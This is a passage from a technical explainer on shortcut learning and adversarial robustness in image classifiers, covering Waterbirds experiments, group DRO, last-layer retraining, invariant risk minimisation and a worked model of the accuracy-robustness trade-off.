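For p = 95%, this is 1.47. The background weight stays at that value, and its influence declines only because the bird weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. The bird weight takes about 6 million units of training time to reach ten times the background weight, and about 14 trillion to reach twenty times. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of background weight to bird weight shrinks this slowly in any task of their type without a geometric skew, and that it shrinks even more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

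The statistical skew alone causes no errors in this small task, because the bird weight is always larger than the background weight, but it makes the classifier vulnerable if the background signal becomes stronger after deployment. To isolate statistical skew in real networks, the team put every image into the training set twice, once with a matching shortcut and once with a clashing one. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the clashing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which max-margin classifier fits the data, so there was still no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unequal set were still more sensitive to changes in the shortcut, both for digits and for small photographs.

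### Memorising the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a model can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature, the counterpart of the bird, is perfectly reliable. In their data, the core value is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The shortcut is +10 or −10 and has the right sign 90% of the time. Another 298 values are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was 100% in training and below 40% in the test. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

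The classifier had combined the shortcut with memorised noise. The calculation is easier with more noise and fewer exceptions, so suppose there are 5,000 noise values and the shortcut is wrong for only 20 of 1,000 training examples. A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut gives those 20 exceptions a margin of −2 and the other 980 examples a margin of 2. The classifier can then use noise to correct the exceptions. Each example's 5,000 random values form a nearly unique pattern, so weights that match the exceptions' patterns can raise their margins by 4 while changing the other margins by only about 0.25 in either direction.

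All the margins are then close to 2. The squared weights add up to about 0.1, with 0.04 from the shortcut and 0.06 from the noise. To get the same margins from the core feature alone, the classifier would need a weight of 2, whose square is 4. The max-margin classifier therefore relies mainly on the shortcut and the noise. A new exception has a different noise pattern, so its margin stays near −2 and the classifier gets it wrong.

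The number of input dimensions matters because the classifier can use the noise dimensions to memorize exceptions. Memorizing an exception's noise pattern raises that example's margin in proportion to the number of noise dimensions, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that the classifier will depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough dimensions for each exception, and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples; their experiment used 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

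The team assumed a shortcut of size 10, against 1 for the core feature, to reflect evidence that networks usually learn shortcuts first. They also tested the theory with losses that don't reward very large margins, for example by adding a penalty on the square of the score. Training then favours similar margins for all examples, which are hard to achieve with a rule that combines a shortcut with memorised exceptions. On Waterbirds, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. This supports the explanation, although even the best of them misclassified about a fifth of the worst group.

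### Simple features first

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) attributes shortcuts to a preference for simple features. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. The boundary needs one piece if the positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of zero, and four if they alternate in five bands.

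In one experiment, the team made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Four well-known network types reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones from either class barely changed the networks' output, while randomizing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs also contained enough information to classify most images.

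The preference can persist even when it lowers accuracy. In another experiment, a simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and several complicated features each did so 100% of the time. Small networks used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. With that feature removed, the same networks reached 100%.

Shah and colleagues also connect this to adversarial perturbations. A classifier that uses only one feature is much easier to fool than one that uses many, because an attacker doesn't have to change many features at once. For the stacked images, they computed a single perturbation that worked on many images, and over 99% of it fell on the digit. Relying on a simple feature can therefore make a network vulnerable to both a change of setting and an attack.

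Simplicity bias can explain Waterbirds only if the background is a simpler feature than the bird. That seems likely, because large areas of blue or green are probably easier to detect than the shape of a beak, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that shortcuts are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had used partly artificial datasets to demonstrate extreme simplicity bias because features are hard to define in real ones.

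### Where the explanations differ

All three teams show that training may not use a core feature even when that feature is enough to predict the label. A preference for simple features can't explain this in the linear examples, where the bird and the background are equally simple. Puli and colleagues add that this preference early in training doesn't explain why networks fail to switch to a better feature later.

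Puli and colleagues blame the tendency of training to maximise margins, but Shah and colleagues found that their networks did not maximise them, since a classifier that used every feature would have had a much larger margin than one that used only the simplest. Both can be right, because the mathematical result about max-margin classifiers is about linear models, and Shah and colleagues trained nonlinear networks.

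Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew requires some birds to be harder to classify than others, while Puli and colleagues' explanation requires a strong shortcut and enough noise for the network to memorise the exceptions. Real pictures probably meet all these conditions. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a network scored 6.7% on the worst group after one pass through the training set, so it was classifying almost entirely by background. Fully trained networks correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of new ones. The early result fits both simplicity bias and the statistical skew, and the later one suggests that the networks had partly memorised the exceptions.

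### When larger models do worse

If memorised exceptions are part of the problem, a larger model might make it worse because it can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* using weighted training, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups counted equally.

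In an experiment on Waterbirds, researchers kept a trained network fixed and varied the size of a classifier on top of it. The best worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, came from a classifier with 90 features. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image reached 57.6% at best. The researchers found the same pattern in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the shortcut. As they widened the network, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% to below 40%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

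"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proposes that large models favour whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise. It illustrates this with 3,000 artificial examples in which the shortcut is easy to read from the input and agrees with the label 90% of the time. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The core feature is noisy, so even the best rule based on it would get about 16% of the examples wrong, leaving roughly 480 to memorise. The large model therefore uses the shortcut. A small model can't memorise the 300 exceptions, which each carry extra weight in training, so it gets a lower loss from the core feature. If the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, it would leave 1,500 exceptions and lose its advantage.

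The finding is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, so the main harm of size was that reweighting helped less. The harm also depended on a large majority group and a shortcut more informative than the core feature. When the team discarded images until all four groups were the same size, leaving less than 5% of the Waterbirds images, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, better than the best weighted model trained on all of it.

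Reweighting examples has a different effect from discarding them. A linear model that can fit every example converges to the same max-margin classifier whatever the weights are, but discarding examples changes which ones the model has to fit, and so can change the classifier.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network using the weighted examples. The 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with fixed weights that count every group equally, after tuning all three:

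| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Fixed group weights | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

These results depend on preventing the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Once every group's training loss is near zero, group DRO has no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, it reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, and on CelebA it did no better than ordinary training. It worked well when the team stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large weights. Without group DRO, the same penalty was harmful. Ordinary training with it scored 21.3% on the worst group in Waterbirds, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and training reduced the average loss at their expense.

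Average accuracy falls slightly as worst-group accuracy improves. This is expected when the test set has the same mix of groups as the training set, because the background helps predict the label there. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for a regression model.

Someone also has to identify the shortcut and label the groups, though the labels needn't be perfect. On CelebA, the team replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, added four irrelevant attributes, and still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually convenient because it has many more minority examples than a random split would provide. Delzer and Bender tested remedies without this advantage. In their tests, an automatic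 method for labelling groups performed poorly with complex features and very small groups. The most consistent remedy was to add edited versions of the training images that broke the link between the shortcut and the label.

### What the network had already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues found that much of the problem lies in a network's last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a decision. They trained a network normally on Waterbirds, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise the birds.

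The team confirmed this by testing ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background:

| Share of training images with a matching background | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network that had never seen birds on mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data, once the background was removed. The shortcut had far more effect on how the network weighed the bird against the background than on its ability to recognise the bird.

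These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied many of the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining, using stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in one half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could identify the other half with high accuracy. When the digit matched in all of them, a new last layer could still do this if the other half was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. So a network can represent a feature internally without using it in its decisions, but a much simpler shortcut that always works in training can prevent the network from learning the feature well.

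Le and colleagues found another limit of retraining the last layer, using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the values passed to the last layer responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A new last layer can ignore such a value, but it can't separate its two signals. The evidence for these mixed responses comes from maps of where the values were most active, which the team acknowledge may be inaccurate.

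### Modelling the whole picture

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image, and can stop improving once it can predict the label from the background. A generative classifier instead learns what images of each class look like by estimating the probability of the image x given each label y. It then uses Bayes' theorem to choose the label with the highest p(x | y) × p(y). To estimate p(x | y) well, it has to model the bird as well as the background.

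*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests the idea with diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. To classify an image, the method adds noise to it, uses the model to predict that noise given each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. On Waterbirds, it reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group and 96.8% on data like the training set without using group labels, compared with 32.2% and 88.8% for ordinary training.

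The ordinary classifier's score is so low partly because the researchers trained every model from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining. For the same reason, the 79.4% isn't directly comparable with the results above 90% for group DRO and last-layer retraining, which also used group labels. The generative and ordinary classifiers also had different network designs, which may account for some of the gap. On a set of online comments, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary one (61.4% versus 53.3%) but lower accuracy on familiar data (79.8% versus 90.6%).

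### When there is more than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, which also defines its groups. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. They found that remedies that reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on the other, including methods that used group labels for only one of them.

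Removing one shortcut can make a linear classifier rely more on another. If two shortcuts are equally strong and always agree, the solution with the smallest weights gives them equal weight. If one is then removed, the other's weight must double to produce the same scores. Balancing the groups by background likewise doesn't make the second shortcut less predictive. A good worst-group score therefore shows robustness only to the shortcuts used to define the groups.

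### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, in which the shortcut's reliability varies. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them, and posed this problem:

minimise the total of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all environments e,
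where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment at once.

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means that w acts on the output of Φ.

In Colored MNIST, the two parts of the training data are the environments. If Φ passed on only the colour, the best classifier would give the label indicated by the colour a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier would be best in both. The digit is equally reliable in both, so a classifier that uses only the digit meets the condition.

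The exact condition is hard to enforce, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. For each environment, the penalty measures how quickly the loss would change if all the model's scores were scaled slightly up or down. This rate is zero if the scores are best for that environment. The method reached 66.9% on the test data, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and a maximum of 75% from the digit alone. On the training data it scored only 70.8%, well below ordinary training, so a routine check on held-out data from the training environments would have favored ordinary training.

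Colored MNIST has only one shortcut, and two environments are enough to expose it, but data with many shortcuts can require more. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in their linear model, invariant risk minimization is guaranteed to find the core features only if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions.

A case with two shortcuts and two environments shows the problem. The table gives the average value of each shortcut for examples with label +1. The averages for label −1 are the same with the opposite sign, and the noise is the same everywhere.

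| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut u | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Shortcut v | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Combination 2u + v | 5 | 5 | −4 |

Neither shortcut would pass the test alone, because each varies between the two training environments. The combination 2u + v is equally predictive in both, so the method can't distinguish it from a core feature, but it points to the wrong label in the new setting. A third training environment with the values in the last column would rule it out. In general, a misleading combination must satisfy one equation per environment and has one adjustable coefficient per spurious dimension. With at least as many spurious dimensions as environments, such a combination is normally available, and using it lowers the training loss.

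Photographs can contain many spurious dimensions, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that most practical datasets have at most three or four training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear model can nearly satisfy the penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data that differ enough from the training set. This may help explain why ordinary training performed about as well as specialised methods in DomainBed, a later benchmark comparison.

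## A worked model: one reliable feature against ten thousand weak ones

In Waterbirds the shortcut is a single obvious cue. High-dimensional inputs also allow a subtler kind of brittle feature, made up of thousands of cues that are each almost useless on their own. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies this using an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The task is simple enough that we can work out every accuracy by hand.

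### Pooling weak features

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, and their random variations are independent of one another:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p
x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1)

Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. When the label is +1, a weak feature has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is positive only slightly more often than negative. Its sign matches the label with probability Φ(0.03) = 51.2%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

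The average of all the weak features has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d = 0.01, because independent variations largely cancel. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label with probability

Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) = 99.87%.

About 3,000 weak features together match the 95% accuracy of x₁. The most accurate rule possible uses both kinds of feature and scores 99.95%, but it relies mostly on the weak ones. In log-odds, x₁ always contributes 2.9 in one direction or the other, while the weak features together typically contribute 18. So x₁ changes the answer only when the weak features' average is within 0.005 of zero.

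### Shifts that add up and shifts that cancel

Now suppose someone moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. For an example with label +1, the mean of each weak feature falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

| Number of weak features | Accuracy of their average | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
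| 10,000 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The shift is 6% of a feature's standard deviation and barely affects the accuracy of any single feature. But it reverses almost all of the average's predictions, and the more accurate the average was before the shift, the less accurate it is afterward.

After the shift, the weak features have exactly the distribution that normally goes with the other label. They would have the same distribution in a new setting where their correlation with the label had reversed. For these features, an adversarial perturbation is therefore equivalent to an extreme correlation shift.

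The damage depends more on the direction of the shifts than on their size. If each weak feature moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the average typically moves by only 0.06/√10,000 = 0.0006, and accuracy is still 99.86%. Random shifts fifty times as large would still leave accuracy at 83%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the same effect for any linear classifier. If w holds the weights and δ the changes to the input, the score changes by w·δ. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε does the most damage by matching the signs of the weights, which changes the score by

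ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

This total grows with the number of dimensions, although no single value changes by more than ε. Random noise has an expected effect of zero. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers can withstand random noise about √d times as large as the smallest harmful perturbation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388.

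However, a shift doesn't have to be perfectly aimed to cause errors. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as one who can use every direction, so with 1% of the directions, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as large. Larger shifts also need less coordination. In the worked model, if each weak feature moves by 0.6 and 55% of them move towards the wrong label, accuracy falls to about 0.5%.

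A new scanner can produce a coordinated shift without anyone intending it. Suppose it makes every image slightly darker, which lowers every weak feature by 0.06 regardless of the label. Examples with label +1 now average −0.03, and those with label −1 average −0.09. The classifier predicts −1 almost every time and is right about half the time. But its AUC hardly changes, so a new cut-off would restore its accuracy. To push accuracy far below 50%, the scanner's effect would have to differ between the two labels.

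The darkening adds up here because all the weights are positive. If half of them were negative, the darkening's effects would cancel. A scanner change is therefore most dangerous when it matches the pattern of the classifier's weights. Such a match is likely if the training images came from two scanners with different disease rates, as in the hospital X-rays.

Real classifiers also tolerate random changes much better than changes chosen to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the weights, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In another experiment, a neural network got 89.4% of adversarial digits wrong. Training on adversarial digits lowered that error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type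 of noise.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compared random changes with deliberately chosen ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| On chosen changes | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% |
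| For robustness to most random changes | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Robey and colleagues also proved that, for two classes with normally distributed features, the accuracy lost by withstanding most random perturbations, even 99% of them, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the accuracy lost by withstanding every perturbation does not shrink. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same contrast for linear regression. Testing a high-dimensional classifier with random noise therefore gives little information about how it handles the worst perturbations.

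### The trade-off theorem

A better training method can't escape the problem in this task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier is right on at least a fraction 1 − δ of ordinary examples, its accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can move each feature by 2η. With p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore scores at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% scores at most 76%.

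The proof compares ordinary and attacked inputs that are conflicting, meaning that x₁ points to one label and the weak features come from the distribution of the other. Among ordinary examples, 5% are conflicting, and x₁ is wrong in all of them. Under attack, 95% are conflicting, and x₁ is right in all of them. The classifier cannot distinguish conflicting inputs that an attacker has changed from those that occur naturally.

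Suppose the classifier follows x₁ on a fraction c of the inputs where x₁ and the weak features conflict. This makes it wrong on 0.05c of ordinary examples but right on 0.95c of attacked examples, which is 19 times as many. Suppose it also predicts the opposite label on a fraction a of the inputs where x₁ and the weak features agree. This adds 0.95a to its ordinary error rate but only 0.05a to its accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack is therefore 0.95c + 0.05a, which can't exceed 19 times its ordinary error rate of 0.05c + 0.95a.

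A rule that uses only x₁ scores 95% with or without the attack, which equals the bound for δ = 0.05. The most accurate rule for ordinary data scores 99.95% without the attack but 0.6% under it, where the bound is 1.0%. More training data would not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) similarly concludes, for a broader group of models, that the trade-off comes entirely from features that are both useful and non-robust.

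### What training does with the weak features

The theorem doesn't establish which classifier training will produce. Tsipras and colleagues worked this out for the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear method, assuming that p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 weak features). Under these assumptions, ordinary training produces a classifier that is more than 99% accurate on ordinary examples but less than 1% accurate under attack.

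Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each example. It gives every weak feature a weight of zero and relies on x₁ alone, so the model's accuracy is p with or without an attack. The weak features become useless because the attacker's shift makes each of them point to the wrong label on average. A feature is worth using only if its average link to the label is stronger than the shift it may undergo, and combining ten thousand features below that threshold does not help.

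The team looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a certain threshold. On the training images, adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack from 98.4% to 94.1% but raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. Ordinary training on just a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier.

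On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel value lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, since the adversarially trained network may have generalised badly for other reasons. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that it then acts like extra data, because a good digit classifier should ignore small changes.

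### Accidental correlations

So far, every weak feature has had a real link to the label. In practice, training estimates these links from a limited sample, and with many features, some will seem useful by chance.

Take a feature that has nothing to do with the label. In a sample of n examples, its correlation with the label will be close to zero but rarely exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of d such correlations is approximately

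√(2 ln d / n).

For 10,000 irrelevant features and 1,000 examples, this approximation puts the largest accidental correlation at 0.14, slightly above the typical value of about 0.13. A weak feature in the worked model has a true correlation of only 0.03, so a high correlation in the sample is poor evidence that a feature is useful. About one in six weak features will have a sample correlation with the wrong sign. Reducing the largest accidental correlation to 0.03 would take about 20,000 examples.

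Fan, Han and Liu (2013) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*. They repeatedly drew 60 examples of either 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables and recorded the highest correlation between the first variable and any other, which was higher with 6,400 variables. A combination of just four unrelated variables could be practically indistinguishable from the first in the sample.

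Accidental correlations with the label also add up. Suppose a classifier weights each feature by its correlation with the label in 1,000 training examples. With only the 10,000 weak features, it classifies about 98% of new examples correctly. If the input also contains 90,000 irrelevant features, accuracy falls to about 81%, even though it still gets essentially every training example right. Fan and colleagues call this noise accumulation. In their example, only 10 of 1,000 features differed between two classes. The classes were easy to separate using the best 2 or 40 features, but not using 200 or all 1,000.

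The accidental weights also make an attack easier. To cancel the score of a typical example, an attacker has to move each feature by 0.03 for the plain average of the weak features, but only by about 0.0034 for the classifier with 90,000 irrelevant features. The irrelevant features don't help predict the correct answer, but an attacker who knows their weights can use all of them.

Statisticians often call these chance patterns spurious correlations, as Fan and colleagues do. Unlike shortcuts, these patterns fail when tested on held-out examples.

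Fan and colleagues use the term incidental endogeneity for a problem closer to shortcuts, in which variables have real but unintended correlations with what a statistical model leaves unexplained. This becomes more likely as researchers measure more variables and merge data from more sources. The team looked for it in 148 tissue samples from prostate cancer patients, using 12,718 genes to predict the activity of one other gene. They measured the genes' correlations with the prediction errors, then did the same after shuffling the data to break any real relationship. The unshuffled data had more strong correlations, so chance could not explain them all.

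### Too little overlap to reweight

If developers know how a new setting differs from the training data, they can try to correct for it by importance weighting. This counts each training example in proportion to how much more common it is in the new setting:

weight of x = q(x) / p(x)

Here p is the training distribution and q is the new one. An input three times as common in the new setting as in training gets a weight of 3. With these weights, the average loss on the training examples is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the new setting, as long as every input that can occur there can also occur in training.

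The method works badly when a few examples carry most of the weight, since the estimate then depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size, roughly n divided by the average squared weight, measures this as the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative.

Suppose a new scanner adds 0.03 to every weak feature, and consider only examples with the same label. For one feature, the average squared weight is e^(0.03²) = 1.0009, so almost nothing is lost. But the features are independent, so their contributions multiply. For 10,000 features the result is

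e^(10,000 × 0.03²) = e⁹ ≈ 8,100.

The effective sample size is about 1/8,100 of the training set, so a million training examples are equivalent to about 123. The fraction would be 1/2.5 with 1,000 features and 1 in 66 million with 20,000. The median weight is 0.011 for training examples and would be 90 for examples from the new setting, because most of the training data comes from a region where examples from the new setting rarely fall.

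Researchers who study cause and effect have the same difficulty when they compare treated and untreated people. The comparison requires overlap, which means that people with any given set of characteristics could have ended up in either group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that the researchers have captured everything relevant, but also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap.

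D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, calculated how much overlap limits the differences between treated and untreated groups. If the groups are equally large and everyone's probability of treatment given their characteristics is between 10% and 90%, then with 10,000 independent characteristics of variance 1, the groups' means can differ by at most 0.027 on average across characteristics. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of characteristics. The condition is stricter for normally distributed characteristics, because any difference in means produces some extreme values that violate it.

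D'Amour and colleagues show that the common remedy of discarding people from the regions without overlap may discard nearly everyone. If the groups' means differ by 0.06 in each of 10,000 independent, normally distributed characteristics, fewer than 1.4% of people meet the 10% condition. They suggest looking for methods that instead remove information about group membership from the characteristics. Training the X-ray classifiers with a penalty on features that revealed an image's source was a similar approach.

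Poor overlap across the whole input may not matter if the difference between the settings depends on only a few features, or if the classifier uses only features that overlap well. A rule based on x₁ alone works equally well with the old and new scanners and needs no reweighting.

### Independence and other assumptions

Much of this depends on the assumption that the weak features vary independently. If every pair of them has a correlation of r once the label is fixed, the variance of their average is

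(1 + (d − 1)r) / d.

With r = 0.01 and 10,000 features, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10 instead of 0.01, and accuracy falls from 99.87% to 61.7%. More features would hardly help, because they all share the same noise. A classifier can sometimes subtract shared noise if other features contain the noise without the signal, but this example has no such features.

Correlation weakens the overlap argument in the same way. If the 10,000 features were 100 independent ones, each copied 100 times, a shift of 0.03 would leave an effective sample size 91% of the original. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar exception for characteristics whose variation comes mostly from a few underlying factors. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so finding out how much image size matters requires measurements at several resolutions. Experiments with classifiers trained only on patterns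 people cannot see suggest that photographs do contain useful non-robust features.

The trade-off also requires the reliable feature to be imperfect. If p were 1, a rule based on x₁ would always be right, and the theorem would set no limit. With p = 0.99, giving up the weak features would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. The accuracy lost by making a model robust depends on how good the remaining features are. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

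If the attacker can move each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features still scores 97.7%, better than x₁. Relying on x₁ is better only when the attacker can move each feature by more than about 0.014.

Neural networks aren't linear, so these sums don't carry over exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that behave linearly within small regions of the input space. Moving from an image towards an adversarial version of it crossed many of these regions, and more than moving in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption that a network is close to linear around each image. Small effects can still add up in a nonlinear network, but the worked model can't predict by how much.

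### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in real image classification. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. In a set of photographed house numbers, the closest were 0.094 apart, three times the limit, after the team removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Handwritten digits and a selection of ImageNet photographs were also well separated, except for a few faulty examples.

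If all possible examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It can do this by choosing the class with the nearest possible example, because the changed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its normally distributed features can take any value in either class and the two classes overlap.

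The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because samples from the artificial task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, any two examples are almost certain to differ greatly in at least one of them. Among a thousand examples of each label, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, compared with an attack limit of 0.06. Some classifier could therefore be accurate and robust on every example in that sample, but the theorem shows that no classifier can be both on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular images, not the whole distribution, though they expect very similar images from different classes to be rare.

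Their experiments suggest that much of the difficulty is in making robustness generalise to new images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this gap for some methods. With one method, it raised accuracy on unchanged images of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout was still more accurate on the unchanged images, at 96.7%.

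A shortage of data could explain part of that loss of accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a result by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a different task with normally distributed features, robust learning needs about √d / ln d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is about 11 times as many for 10,000 dimensions. With enough data, a classifier for that task can be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that robust classifiers which generalise well are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

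Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a more optimistic result for very flexible two-class classifiers. When an attacker can move an input by ε, the best robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order ε or √ε from the most accurate classifier's boundary, depending on how smooth the most accurate classifier's boundary is. But a small distance between boundaries does not guarantee a small difference in accuracy. In the worked model, moving each weak feature by about 0.03 is enough to move a typical example across the averaging rule's boundary, so even a slight change to that boundary can affect most examples.

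## Image classifiers trained only on patterns people cannot see

The worked model assumes that an input contains many weak features that together give an accurate prediction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether real photographs contain similar features. They trained networks on images that looked mislabelled to people, because the only patterns that matched the labels were too faint for people to see.

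### Robust and non-robust features

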